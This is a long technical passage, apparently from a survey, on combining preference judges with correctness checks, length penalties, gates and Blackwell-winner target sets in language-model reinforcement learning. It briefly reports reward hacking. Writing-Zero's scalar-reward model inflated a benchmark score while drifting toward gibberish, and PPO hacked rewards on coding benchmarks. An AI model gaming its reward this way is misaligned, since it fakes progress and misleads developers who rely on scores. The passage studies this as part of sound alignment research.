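In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with far fewer comparisons. For each prompt, their method picks one response at random from the group and compares all the others with it. The judge writes a critique and scores both responses from 0 to 10. A response that scores higher than the randomly picked one gets an advantage of 1, and any other gets −1. If the judge votes more than once, a response has to win every vote to get 1.

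The method doesn't divide by a standard deviation. It drops a prompt if the results are too one-sided, because an unusually good or bad reference response would give almost every other response the same advantage. With groups of 16, it drops the prompt if the advantages sum to 10 or more, or to -10 or less.

The researchers compared this method with GRPO on a scalar reward model, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. On their own writing test, the score rose from 1.23 to 3.84 with comparisons and to 2.83 with scalar rewards. The model trained on comparisons also wrote responses that were 31% shorter on average, with 86% less text explaining how well the response met the request. The scalar version scored higher on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87 against 8.29. Jia and colleagues think reward hacking inflated the higher score, since the scalar version had started to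 produce gibberish.

The difference was smaller, at 3.93 against 3.69, when training started from a model that had already trained on sample answers. Human evaluators preferred the version trained on comparisons in 28 of 166 cases and the scalar version in 18, and called the rest equal. That isn't much evidence either way. The two versions also differ in the judge and the training algorithm, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It is a little surprising that the pairwise judge did so well, because it was less accurate than the scalar model on both of the team's own test sets (57.5% against 64.7% on one).

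*Writing-Zero* adds no length penalty or other term to the policy's reward, so the reduction in length came entirely from the change of judge and algorithm. Jia and colleagues leave combining their approach with rule-based rewards to future work.

### What happens to a weight after normalisation

GRPO can turn scalar rewards into comparisons even without a pairwise judge. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows this for groups of two. The mean of two unequal rewards lies halfway between them, and the standard deviation is half the gap. The advantages are therefore 1 and −1 however large the gap is, and the update depends only on which response has the higher reward.

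Now take y from the policy in training and y' from its previous version. On average, the preference part of the training objective is

P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y) = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1.

This is the preference term of Nash learning from human feedback with the previous policy as the opponent, except for the factor of 2 and the constant. The KL terms differ, because Nash learning uses reverse KL while GRPO's usual penalty acts like forward KL, according to Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, which ignores the limit on update size.

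The same arithmetic makes a penalty weight hard to use in groups of two. Suppose the judge prefers a response that is 200 tokens longer than its rival, so the win rates are 1 and 0. At λ = 0.05 per hundred tokens, the penalty narrows the gap between the totals from 1 to 0.9, but the advantages remain 1 and −1. The penalty on the extra tokens has no effect on the update until it reaches 1, and it reverses the update once it exceeds 1.

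In larger groups, a weight can have a more gradual effect. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every term in the group equally, so it doesn't change how many tokens a given difference in win rate can offset, but it does change how strongly the group affects the policy relative to the KL penalty and other prompts. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, a response's advantage approaches its reward minus the policy's mean reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If the judge finds almost no difference between the responses to a prompt, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it greatly magnifies the added term.

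The three-response cycle is an extreme case, because in a group with one copy each of A, B and C, every win rate is 0.5. With lengths of 600, 400 and 200 tokens, the totals are 0.5 − 6λ, 0.5 − 4λ and 0.5 − 2λ. Their differences from the mean are −2λ, 0 and 2λ, and their standard deviation is 1.63λ. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation cancels λ and gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for every positive λ, so setting λ to 0.001 as a tie-breaker produces the same update as setting it to 1.

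If all training groups have three responses, λ has no gradual effect on this cycle. A group such as A, A and B has only two different totals, and after the division only their order and the number of copies matter. The penalty doesn't change that order in any such group while λ is below 0.15, so every λ between 0 and 0.15 produces the same updates.

We can also work out where these updates balance if there is no KL penalty. A and C must have equal shares, a, and the share b of B must satisfy

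b² − (√3 − 1)ab − 2a² = 0.

This gives b ≈ 1.83a, so the policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 26%, 48% and 26%. The mean length is still 400 tokens. This calculation uses the exact average update and the judge's probabilities, so real training would be noisier. Larger groups allow more combinations of responses, and some of these do respond gradually to λ.

The simplest way to make the weight matter again is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. In the group of A, B and C, the advantages are then −2λ, 0 and 2λ, so a λ ten times as large has ten times the effect. On average, these updates follow the payoff of the penalised preference game, so their target is its equilibrium. In a group of G responses, the effective λ is (G − 1)/G times the chosen value, because each response's own length counts towards the group mean. With eight responses, λ = 0.08 acts like 0.07.

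*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs that skip the division, though with rewards for meeting task criteria instead of win rates. (Another option is to normalise each preference dimension separately before adding them up.)

### Putting correct answers first

Win rates are bounded, like the payoffs of the preference game, so a large enough correctness weight can outrank any preference.

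Suppose four responses have win rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth are correct. The fourth response's win rate is 0.8 below the first's, so any correctness weight μ above 0.8 ranks both correct responses above both wrong ones. The gap could be larger in another group but can never exceed 1, so a weight above 1 ranks correct responses above wrong ones for every group and every judge.

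| μ | First (wrong, 0.9) | Second (correct, 0.6) | Third (wrong, 0.4) | Fourth (correct, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.34 | −0.34 | −1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.30 | −1.30 | −0.56 |
| 1 | −0.23 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 1.24 | −1.24 | 0.68 |

The table shows the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation. At μ = 0.5, the popular wrong answer still gets a positive advantage and the unpopular correct one a negative advantage. At μ = 1, both advantages have the opposite sign.

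Raising μ much further almost eliminates the judge's influence in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. The two wrong answers have win rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and their advantages differ by 1.71 without a correctness reward, by 0.56 at μ = 2, and by only 0.10 at μ = 10. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, the correctness reward cancels and the advantages are those in the first row for any μ. With a large μ, the judge therefore has much more influence on prompts that the model always or never gets right than on prompts that it sometimes gets right.

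A scalar reward model's scores may also fall within a known range, but that range can be wide. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that scores open-ended answers from −5 to 5, then added 0.5 for correct formatting and subtracted a length penalty with a weight of 2. The judge's scores for two answers can differ by 10 points, so a well-written answer in the wrong format can easily outrank a poor one in the right format. A format reward would need a weight above 10 to rule this out.

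### An average that never moves

Each comparison is worth one point, which the judge gives to one response or splits between the two. The average win rate in a group is therefore always 0.5. It stays the same however much the model improves during training, because the model's responses are compared only with each other.

The average total reward is 0.5, plus μ times the share of correct answers, minus λ times the mean cost, so only the added terms can change it during training. If it falls, answers might be getting longer, but a developer can't tell from this whether judges like them more. With scalar rewards, GRPO also subtracts the group mean before each update, but the developer can still record that mean. Jia and colleagues tracked progress with a separate scalar reward model that they didn't use for training.

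For open-ended tasks, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, instead describes scoring each new response against a reference answer that the developers had prepared for the prompt. A judge gave the response −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether it was worse than, similar to or better than the reference. Since the reference doesn't improve along with the policy, the average score can rise. But once every response beats the reference, they all score 1 and the comparison no longer distinguishes them. Jia and colleagues similarly rejected older responses as references because the policy would soon surpass them.

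### How training reports combine the rewards

For instructions with checkable constraints, *MiniMax-M1* used two rewards, one from a program that checks whether the response meets the constraint and one from a model that judges the response's quality. It also changed the mix of the two kinds of reward during training. It started with only reasoning tasks that a program could check, such as maths and programming, then gradually added general tasks to keep the model from losing its earlier skills.

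To keep the judge from favouring long answers, they mainly watched for answers that grew longer without getting better, and recalibrated the judge as soon as this happened, rather than relying on a fixed length penalty. They had first tried to fix the judge in advance with more varied training data and adversarial examples, but this often failed once reinforcement learning began. They also used reward shaping, clipping and normalisation to reduce the effect of extreme scores.

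NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains in separate stages, first on verifiable rewards, then on human preferences, and then on verifiable rewards again. In the preference stage, the judge compares each response with the next in a circle, which takes only G comparisons for G responses. A length bonus that averages zero over the group favours shorter responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same length adjustment but compares all pairs. It also adopts a conciseness bonus that depends on response quality, so that the model doesn't learn to write short, poor answers.

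In its post on the K2 model, Kimi calls combining verifiable and non-verifiable rewards the key challenge for general reinforcement learning. It gives maths as its example of a verifiable task and writing a research report as its example of a non-verifiable one. K2 learns from verifiable rewards and from its own evaluations of its outputs against written criteria.

Several smaller projects apply length control only to responses that win. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) multiplies the reward of each winning response by a factor that is largest for the shortest winner. It also has each pair judged in both orders, because judges may favour a response for its position. *SERL* (2025) also gives shorter winners larger rewards, and it ignores comparisons between responses of very different lengths. Ignoring these comparisons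 stops long answers from winning just because they are long, but it also discards the judge's assessment of whether a much longer answer is worth reading.

A bonus for short winners can still put a worse answer ahead of a better one. *Think When You Need* (2025) deals with this by limiting the size of the bonus. In each comparison, the better response gets α and the worse one gets −α. If the better response is also shorter, the amounts become α + β and −α − β. Now suppose that the best of N responses is the longest and the second best is the shortest. The best response wins all its comparisons without a bonus and gets (N − 1)α. The second best loses once and wins N − 2 times with a bonus, for a total of (N − 2)(α + β) − α. The best response stays ahead only if

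β < 2α/(N − 2).

With eight responses, β must be less than a third of α, and with 16 it must be less than a seventh. A developer who increases the group size to get more precise win rates therefore has to reduce the length bonus.

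## Writing rules and checks into the comparison

A developer can also leave the reward and the training algorithm alone and change which response wins. A program or a second judge checks each response, a rule combines the result with the first judge's preference, and the policy trains on an ordinary pair with a winner and a loser. This works with any algorithm that learns from pairs. One of the most common, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the policy's probability of the winner relative to the loser without a separate reward model.

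### Gates

A judge who picks one overall winner can overlook a safety problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical safety, warns that a response can win because it is clear and confident even when it is less accurate or less safe. A gate prevents this by making any response that fails a check lose to any response that passes:

P_gate(y ≻ y') = 1 if only y passes, 0 if only y' passes, and P(y ≻ y') if both pass or both fail.

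The probabilities for the two orders still add up to one, so the preference game works as before. Without KL regularisation, a gate keeps avoidable failures out of the equilibrium, just as a penalty above 0.5 does.

With KL regularisation, some failures remain. Suppose the judge is indifferent between two responses that both pass or both fail, and the policy fails with probability f. A failing response wins against the policy with probability f/2, and a passing one with probability 1/2 + f/2. The difference is always 1/2, so the equilibrium formula implies that the gate multiplies the odds of failure by exp(−0.5/τ). If the reference policy fails 20% of the time, the trained policy fails 0.17% of the time at τ = 0.1, but 8.4% at τ = 0.5. A developer using a penalty could raise λ to reduce failures further, but a gate has no such setting because a win probability can't go above 1.

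Human annotators can apply a gate too. The annotation guidelines for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety preferences, classify ranking an unsafe answer above a safe one as a logical error. Under the same guidelines, a safe answer that offers advice and facts ranks above a flat refusal.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a gate as a simple baseline. Its data has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. If both answers are harmless, the more helpful one wins, and if only one is harmless, that one wins.

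Pairs in which both responses fail need a separate rule. If the judge's usual preference decides these pairs, training may teach the model to write more helpful unsafe answers. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) ranks less helpful unsafe responses above more helpful ones. In its example, four responses are ranked from most to least helpful, and only the first and third are safe. The combined order is first, third, fourth, second. This ordering makes sense if a more helpful answer to a dangerous request does more harm.

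*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) picks each training pair from a larger set of candidate responses. The winner is the safe response with the best combined score for helpfulness and safety, which makes short refusals less likely to win. The loser is the most harmful candidate. If every candidate is safe and helpful, the one with the worst combined score loses, so the prompt still produces a pair.

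### Requiring several checks to pass

A developer with several rules could give one judge the whole checklist or use a separate judge for each rule. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) proposed the second approach in *The Perfect Blend*, as a "mixture of judges" within a training method called CGPO. They wanted to avoid tuning the weights on different reward models by hand, which they say developers often do by intuition.

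*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes CGPO formally. Each constraint defines a set of acceptable responses, and a response is feasible only if it belongs to every set. CGPO maximises a scalar reward subject to these constraints. Checking the constraints doesn't require that reward, so a pairwise judge could rank the feasible responses instead.

Xu and colleagues report improvements of 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard. They also found that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was prone to severe reward hacking on coding benchmarks, and that CGPO fixed this. But CGPO adds the judges and also changes the optimisation method, so we can't tell from the headline results how much the checks contributed.

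TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes a judge called AllTrueJudge that requires every check to pass. According to TRL's documentation page *Judges*, it returns 1 only if all its component judges return 1. It returns 0 if any returns 0, and −1 if one breaks down. AllTrueJudge evaluates one response at a time, so the developer still has to write the rule for picking a winner from two sets of results. Since version 1.0, the judges have been in the experimental part of the library, which Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* does not promise to keep stable.

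The same documentation gives an example of a custom judge meant to prefer shorter answers, but the comparison is backwards. It returns the index of the first response when that response is longer, so it would choose "The capital of France is Paris." over "Paris". An older edition of the page, Hugging Face's *Judges*, contains the same line. A developer who copied it would train the model to write longer answers, and the training code would run without an error.

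### Correctness first, then preference

A strict priority ranks responses by one criterion first and uses the judge's preference only to break ties. For software agents, the first criterion can be whether the code passes its tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, using a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding.

Each training task is a code repository with a reported issue. The agent searches the repository, edits files and submits a patch, and a test program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it doesn't. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt had nearly fixed the bug.

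The method separates passing attempts from failing ones and compares attempts only within each set. The judge is the model being trained, and it receives a summary of each attempt's actions along with a correct patch that the agent doesn't have while working. It compares failed attempts by how much progress they made towards a fix, and successful ones by how efficient they were, how targeted their changes were and whether they checked their results.

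Each verdict names a winner and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. Wu and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry scores to these verdicts, set scores near the average to zero, and rescale the rest to numbers q between −1 and 1. The final reward is

R = 1 + a₁q for an attempt that passes, and R = a₀q for one that fails.

A passing attempt gets at least 1 − a₁ and a failing one at most a₀, so requiring a₀ + a₁ < 1 keeps every pass above every failure. If both amplitudes were 0.6, a pass could get 0.4 and a failure 0.6. (With win rates, a correctness weight above 1 guarantees the same order.)

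In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so the judge compared only failed attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks the Qwen3 models solved on two benchmarks of real software issues, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with judging | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with judging |
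|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small but all in the same direction. For the 32B model on SWE-bench Verified, the 1.1-point gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7. The three runs repeat only the evaluation, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

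A control experiment makes it more likely that the judge's rankings matter. With random rewards of the same size, the 14B model solved 30.9% of tasks, about the same as with tests only. Judging successful attempts as well didn't help. The average share of tasks solved was 33.1% instead of 33.2%, and the share solved at least once in three tries fell from 46.6% to 44.6%.

Whether changing the amplitude a₀ changes the judge's influence depends on the algorithm. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a₀, just as it can cancel λ. A leave-one-out method, which compares each reward with the average of the others and skips the division, preserves the effect of a₀.

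Fitting Bradley–Terry scores also removes any cycle among the failed attempts. If the cycle is evenly balanced, the scores are equal and the judge's verdicts have no effect on the rewards.

### Adjusting the labels for length

A length penalty can enter at the labelling stage too. The developer subtracts a charge for length from each response's reward before choosing the winner:

r_penalty(y) = r(y) − α·(length of y).

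Training then uses only the label, so the penalty matters only when it changes the winner. At α = 0.001, for example, a response that is 400 tokens longer still wins if its reward is more than 0.4 higher.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In each of four rounds, the model wrote two responses per prompt, a reward model labelled the pair, and the model trained on the labels with DPO. The table gives the results after the fourth round. In the MT-Bench benchmark, GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 10.

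| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Length penalty on the labels | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Length term in the DPO loss | 13.07% | 1,613 | 6.80 |

The penalty on the labels shortened answers by only about 1%. Kim and colleagues say it also made performance worse, but the win rate fell by 0.94 points, which could be noise. Three runs of another method, without a length penalty, gave win rates from 12.58% to 14.23%, a range of 1.65 points.

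They had chosen α after a single round of training. The average length was 1,418 characters without a penalty, and 1,414, 1,406 and 1,433 with α at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The largest penalty produced the longest answers, which suggests that these differences are mostly noise too. They continued with 0.001 because it gave the shortest answers, so we can't tell from this experiment what a stronger penalty would do over four rounds.

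The third row of the table uses a method from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the original labels and adds α times the length difference, winner minus loser, to the margin inside the DPO loss. This weakens the update when the winner is longer and strengthens it when the winner is shorter, so length affects every pair, including those where the winner stays the same.

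Park and colleagues found larger effects in their own experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to their original length. At matched average lengths, models with the length term and a weak KL penalty had win rates almost 20% higher than models in which a strong KL penalty kept answers short.

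Both methods assume a scalar reward. Kim and colleagues used PairRM to label responses, and PairRM is itself a model that compares two responses, so its output has to become a score for each response before the formula can apply. With a general preference model, a developer could instead let y win when

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 > λ(c(y) − c(y')).

This is the payoff of the penalised preference game reduced to its sign, so it can produce the same cycles from Bradley–Terry preferences.

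### How a simple rule creates a cycle

Suppose a developer wants good answers but doesn't want to pay for length when the difference in quality is minor. The instruction to the judge is to prefer the better response, but to choose the shorter one if their quality differs by less than 1 point. The judge receives three responses:

- X has a quality of 8.0 and 600 tokens.
- Y has a quality of 7.2 and 400 tokens.
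- Z has a quality of 6.4 and 200 tokens.

X and Y differ by 0.8 in quality, so the shorter one, Y, wins. Y and Z also differ by 0.8, so Z wins. But X and Z differ by 1.6, so X wins on quality. The rule produces a cycle even though quality and length each put the responses in a consistent order and the judge has made no mistake.

Amos Tversky studied rules like this, which he called lexicographic semiorders, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). A person following such a rule compares two options on the most important attribute and turns to the next only if the difference is small. In one experiment, participants chose between gambles in which a larger prize came with a lower chance of winning. Some preferred the larger prize when the chances were close but the better chance when they were far apart, so their preferences formed cycles. Tversky had selected participants who seemed prone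 to this pattern, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

The cycle arises because X is close in quality to Y, and Y to Z, but X isn't close to Z. A gate or strict priority based on pass or fail doesn't have this problem, because two responses that each have the same outcome as a third also have the same outcome as each other. A cycle with both passing and failing responses would require a failing response to beat a passing one, which the gate rules out. Any remaining cycle must come from the judge's preferences among responses with the same outcome.

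In the preference game, the equilibrium again plays each response a third of the time, with a mean length of 400 tokens. If the threshold is 0.8 or less, X always wins and the length is 600 tokens. If it is above 1.6, Z always wins and the length is 200. Every threshold in between gives the same mixture, so the average length changes in steps as the threshold changes, as it does with λ in the penalised game.

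Sorting quality into fixed bands and preferring the shorter response within a band avoids the cycle. If one band runs from 6 up to 8 and the next starts at 8, the order is X, Z, Y. This rule is always consistent, but a response with a quality of 7.99 loses to a much longer one with a quality of 8. Subtracting a fixed amount of quality per token also avoids cycles. In this example, X ranks first if the penalty is below 0.4 points per hundred tokens, and Z ranks first if it is higher.

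### The cost of having no exchange rate

Under a gate, no amount of quality can make up for breaking the rule. If the limit is 400 tokens, a correct answer of 401 tokens loses to a useless answer of 10. The developer can raise the limit to 450, but can't specify how much better an answer must be to justify 50 more tokens. A gate may be acceptable for a rule such as "the output must be valid code", because a response that breaks the rule has little value. It is a poor fit for length, because a small excess usually does little harm.

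The rule also affects only pairs in which one response passes and the other fails. If a policy fails with probability f, such pairs make up 2f(1 − f) of the total. That is half of all pairs when f is 50%, but only 9.5% when f is 95%, so a model that nearly always breaks a rule gets little training on it. When both responses fail, the gate doesn't distinguish a near miss from a serious violation. A penalty based on the number of tokens over the limit could still favour the near miss.

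Wu and colleagues use failed pairs by having a model judge which attempt made more progress. This can help an agent that never passes the tests, but the comparison is the model's own judgment, and the test program doesn't confirm it.

Changing a rule means relabelling the stored pairs. If the developer saved the judge's preference and the check results separately, a program can relabel them for a gate with little computation. But Behavioral Self-Rewarding never compares a passing attempt with a failing one, so relaxing its priority would require new comparisons. If people applied the rule while ranking answers, as the *BeaverTails* annotators did, people may have to rank them again. With a weighted sum, the developer can change λ and recompute every total from the saved rewards and costs, although the model still has to be retrained.

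## Keeping one comparison per criterion: the Blackwell winner

Gates and priority rules combine all the criteria into a single winner before training starts. A developer can instead keep a separate win probability for each criterion and define the best policy using all of these probabilities. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such definition, the Blackwell winner.

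They introduce it with an invented example about self-driving cars. Policy A drives for comfort and policy B for speed, and 60% of people prefer A overall. A third policy, R, uses A half the time and B half the time. In the preference game, a mixture's win probability is the average over its parts, so R should win 45% of comparisons with A, and no mixture of A and B could beat A. But most people prefer R to both, because A is slow, B is uncomfortable, and R is acceptable in both respects. We can see this from separate comparisons of A and B on comfort and speed, but not from the overall comparisons.

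Only part of this argument carries over to language models. A car can switch policies during a drive, so a passenger experiences R as a blend. A language model that mixes two responses gives each user one or the other, and if judges compare single responses, the mixture's win probability is exactly the average of the two responses' win probabilities. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences between language-model policies this way. For a language-model developer, the benefit of separate criteria is more control over the tradeoffs between them.

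### Target sets

Each criterion j has its own table of win probabilities, and P_j(π ≻ π') is the probability that π beats π' on that criterion. With k criteria, comparing two policies gives a vector of k win probabilities, called the score vector. Preferences on any one criterion may still form cycles.

The developer then chooses a target set S of acceptable score vectors. If S contains a vector, it must also contain every vector that is at least as high on all criteria. Bhatia and colleagues give two sets for the driving example:

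- Comfort and speed must each score at least 0.4.
- Comfort and speed must each score at least 0.3, and their sum must be at least 0.9.

Scores of 0.4 and 0.4 satisfy only the first set, while scores of 0.3 and 0.6 satisfy only the second.

Ideally, a policy's scores would be in S whichever rival it faced. Such a policy may not exist, so the Blackwell winner is the policy with the smallest worst-case distance to S:

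π* = arg min over π of the maximum over π' of dist(P(π ≻ π'), S).

When S is defined by minimum scores, or floors, a simple measure of distance from S is the largest shortfall below any floor. With one criterion and a floor of 1/2, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

Suppose A always wins on comfort and B always wins on speed. If our policy plays A with probability p and its rival plays A with probability q, our scores are

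comfort: 1/2 + (p − q)/2, speed: 1/2 − (p − q)/2.

We get p/2 on comfort against its worst rival, which always plays A, and (1 − p)/2 on speed against its worst rival, which always plays B. The best compromise is p = 1/2, which guarantees 0.25 on each criterion. That guarantee is 0.15 short of the first target set and 0.05 short of the second, but p = 1/2 is still the Blackwell winner for both.

### What weights can't select

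A developer could also average the tables with weights w and find the von Neumann winner of the result. Bhatia and colleagues compare the two approaches in Proposition 1. They first show that every choice of w corresponds to a target set of all score vectors whose weighted average is at least 1/2. The von Neumann winner of the averaged game meets this target against every rival, so its distance from the set is zero.

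The second part uses the same extreme example to show that the reverse fails. If comfort's weight is above 0.5, A beats B in the averaged game and the winner always plays A, while below 0.5 the winner always plays B. At exactly 0.5, all policies tie and each one is a winner, so no weight makes the half-and-half mixture the only winner.

Averaging the criteria with weights can also fail to select a compromise that is a single response. For example, a new policy M drives at a moderate speed. It scores 0.4 on comfort and 0.55 on speed against A, and 0.55 on comfort and 0.4 on speed against B. Always playing M guarantees at least 0.4 on both criteria, which meets both target sets above. But M avoids losing to A in the averaged game only if the weight on comfort is at most 1/3, and avoids losing to B only if that weight is at least 2/3, so no weight makes M the winner.

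Proposition 1 doesn't include a KL penalty, and adding one makes weights more flexible. In the equilibrium formula for the regularised game, a weight w on comfort multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp((w − 0.5)/τ). If the reference policy plays A 90% of the time and τ is 0.1, a weight of about 0.28 gives an even mixture. The weight the developer needs to reach that mixture depends on τ and the reference policy.

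### Moving first and moving second

With one criterion, it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The order can matter when the score is the worst of several criteria. In the extreme example, a player who commits first can guarantee only 0.25 on the worse criterion, while a player who moves second can score 0.5 on both by copying the opponent's policy.

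Self-play training relies on the theorem. Suppose a model tries to maximise the lower of its speed and comfort scores against its own current policy. Any move towards A lowers its speed score, and any move towards B lowers its comfort score, so the best response to every policy is an exact copy of that policy. Self-play therefore never changes the policy, even one that always plays A and would score zero on speed against B.

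We can repair this by letting the opponent choose the criterion along with the response. If it chooses A with comfort as the criterion half the time, and B with speed as the criterion the other half, no policy can average more than 0.25, whoever moves first. But the opponent now has a different task from the policy, so one model can no longer play both roles.

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), David Blackwell asked what a player could achieve on average over many rounds of a game with several scores. A set is approachable if the player can bring their average score vector ever closer to it, whatever the opponent does. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) explains that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every opponent policy, the player could reach the set if they knew that policy before choosing their own.

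In the extreme example, the player can start with either option and then repeat the opponent's previous choice. After T rounds, the two players' counts of A differ by at most one, so both average scores are within 1/(2T) of 0.5.

This guarantee doesn't help much if we need one fixed policy, so Bhatia and colleagues minimise a distance instead. Paxton (2026) adds in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem assumes exact best responses, which language-model training doesn't provide.

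### Computing the winner from comparisons

For a fixed list of d options, finding the Blackwell winner is a convex optimisation problem if S is convex. The scores are averages over the policy's mixture, the distance to a convex set is a convex function, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex, so standard methods can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Only single options need to be checked as rivals, because no mixture of rivals can produce a larger distance.

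The developer estimates each win probability by the share of comparisons won and solves the problem with those estimates. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this method needs on the order of d²k/ε² comparisons to bring the policy's worst shortfall within ε of the best possible, where d is the number of options and k is the number of criteria. They also prove that when the floor is 1/2 on every criterion, no method can do substantially better once the number of comparisons is large enough.

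This result is practical for a short list of driving policies, but a language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to fill in such a table, and each prompt would need its own.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies on an empty road, one with traffic cones and one with other cars. In the first phase, 50 people recruited online compared all ten pairs of policies. They chose which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would rather ride with.

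A cautious policy beat each of the others overall, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the participants' importance ratings.

The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data. The first required minimum scores between 0.2 and 0.4, with the highest for collision risk. The second required a score of at least 0.25 on every criterion, and the scores for aggressiveness and collision risk had to sum to at least 0.9. The Blackwell winner for each set was a mixture that picked a policy at random every 18 time steps. The second mixture used an opportunistic overtaking policy 65% of the time and the cautious policy 31%.

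In the second phase, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The second mixture beat the cautious policy with 66% of preferences, but the first lost with 29%. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.03 for the second mixture, but they hypothesized that at least one of the two mixtures would win, and allowing for two attempts roughly doubles the p-value to 0.06. This is weak evidence for the method, and the first mixture's loss suggests that a poorly chosen target set can do worse than weights.

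The published tables also fit poorly with the assumption that a mixture's score on each criterion is the average of its component policies' scores. Under that assumption, the first-phase data imply that each mixture should beat the cautious policy on conservativeness about 44% of the time, but the first mixture did so 20% of the time and the second 71%. Some of the gap could be noise, since the two phases may have had different participants and the mixtures' behaviour varied between runs. But a drive that keeps switching policies may also look different from an average of its parts.

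### Floors as a control

A floor is easier to state than a weight. A developer can ask for a score of at least 0.4 on accuracy against any rival without deciding how much brevity to give up for accuracy. But no floor above 0.5 can hold against every rival, because a rival can copy the policy and tie it at 0.5. Lower floors on different criteria can conflict, and the developer can't tell which ones do without knowing the win probabilities.

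In the extreme example, two floors can both be met only if they sum to 0.5 or less. The table shows the Blackwell winner for several pairs of floors, using the largest shortfall as the distance.

| Comfort floor | Speed floor | Share of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | anything from 40% to 60% | both floors met |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | both floors met exactly |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 70% | both missed by 0.05 |
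| 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | both missed by 0.15 |

Floors give the developer gradual control here, whereas changing a weight without a KL penalty would switch the policy abruptly from B to A. But the last two rows give the same policy, because once no policy can meet both floors, only the difference between the floors matters. Raising both equally then changes only the reported shortfall. In the first row, the floors are loose enough that many policies satisfy them, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

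Developers can use target sets with ordinary rewards too. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a separate reward for each objective and measures the distance to a target set without assuming that any policy can reach it.

Someone still has to choose the set. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a program could do this, and in the driving study there was no way to tell in advance which of the two sets people would like.

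### Length and correctness as criteria

To add length as a criterion, a program can compare token counts and mark the shorter response as the winner, with a tie counting as 0.5. This removes the need for a weight λ, but a response that is one token shorter gets the same score as one that is 1,000 tokens shorter.

In the earlier cycle, responses of 600, 400 and 200 tokens each beat the next with probability 0.7. If we add brevity as a second criterion and set both floors at 0.5, the Blackwell winner uses the 600-token response 22% of the time, the 200-token response 78% of the time, and never the 400-token response. It guarantees a win probability of 0.39 on both criteria, and its mean length is 289 tokens.

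Suppose the longest response has 6,000 tokens instead of 600. It is still the longest, so every comparison has the same result and the policy doesn't change, but the mean length rises to 1,489 tokens. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per hundred tokens in the payoff, the equilibrium would drop the 6,000-token response.

The worst-case rival causes a further problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if an opponent can freely choose both the criterion and the rival policy, every policy may look bad. For brevity, the opponent can choose a rival that always gives an empty response. Any policy that never does the same then scores zero, and to score 0.25 it would have to leave half its responses empty. (Their training algorithm for language models limits this by penalising rivals that stray far from the reference policy.)

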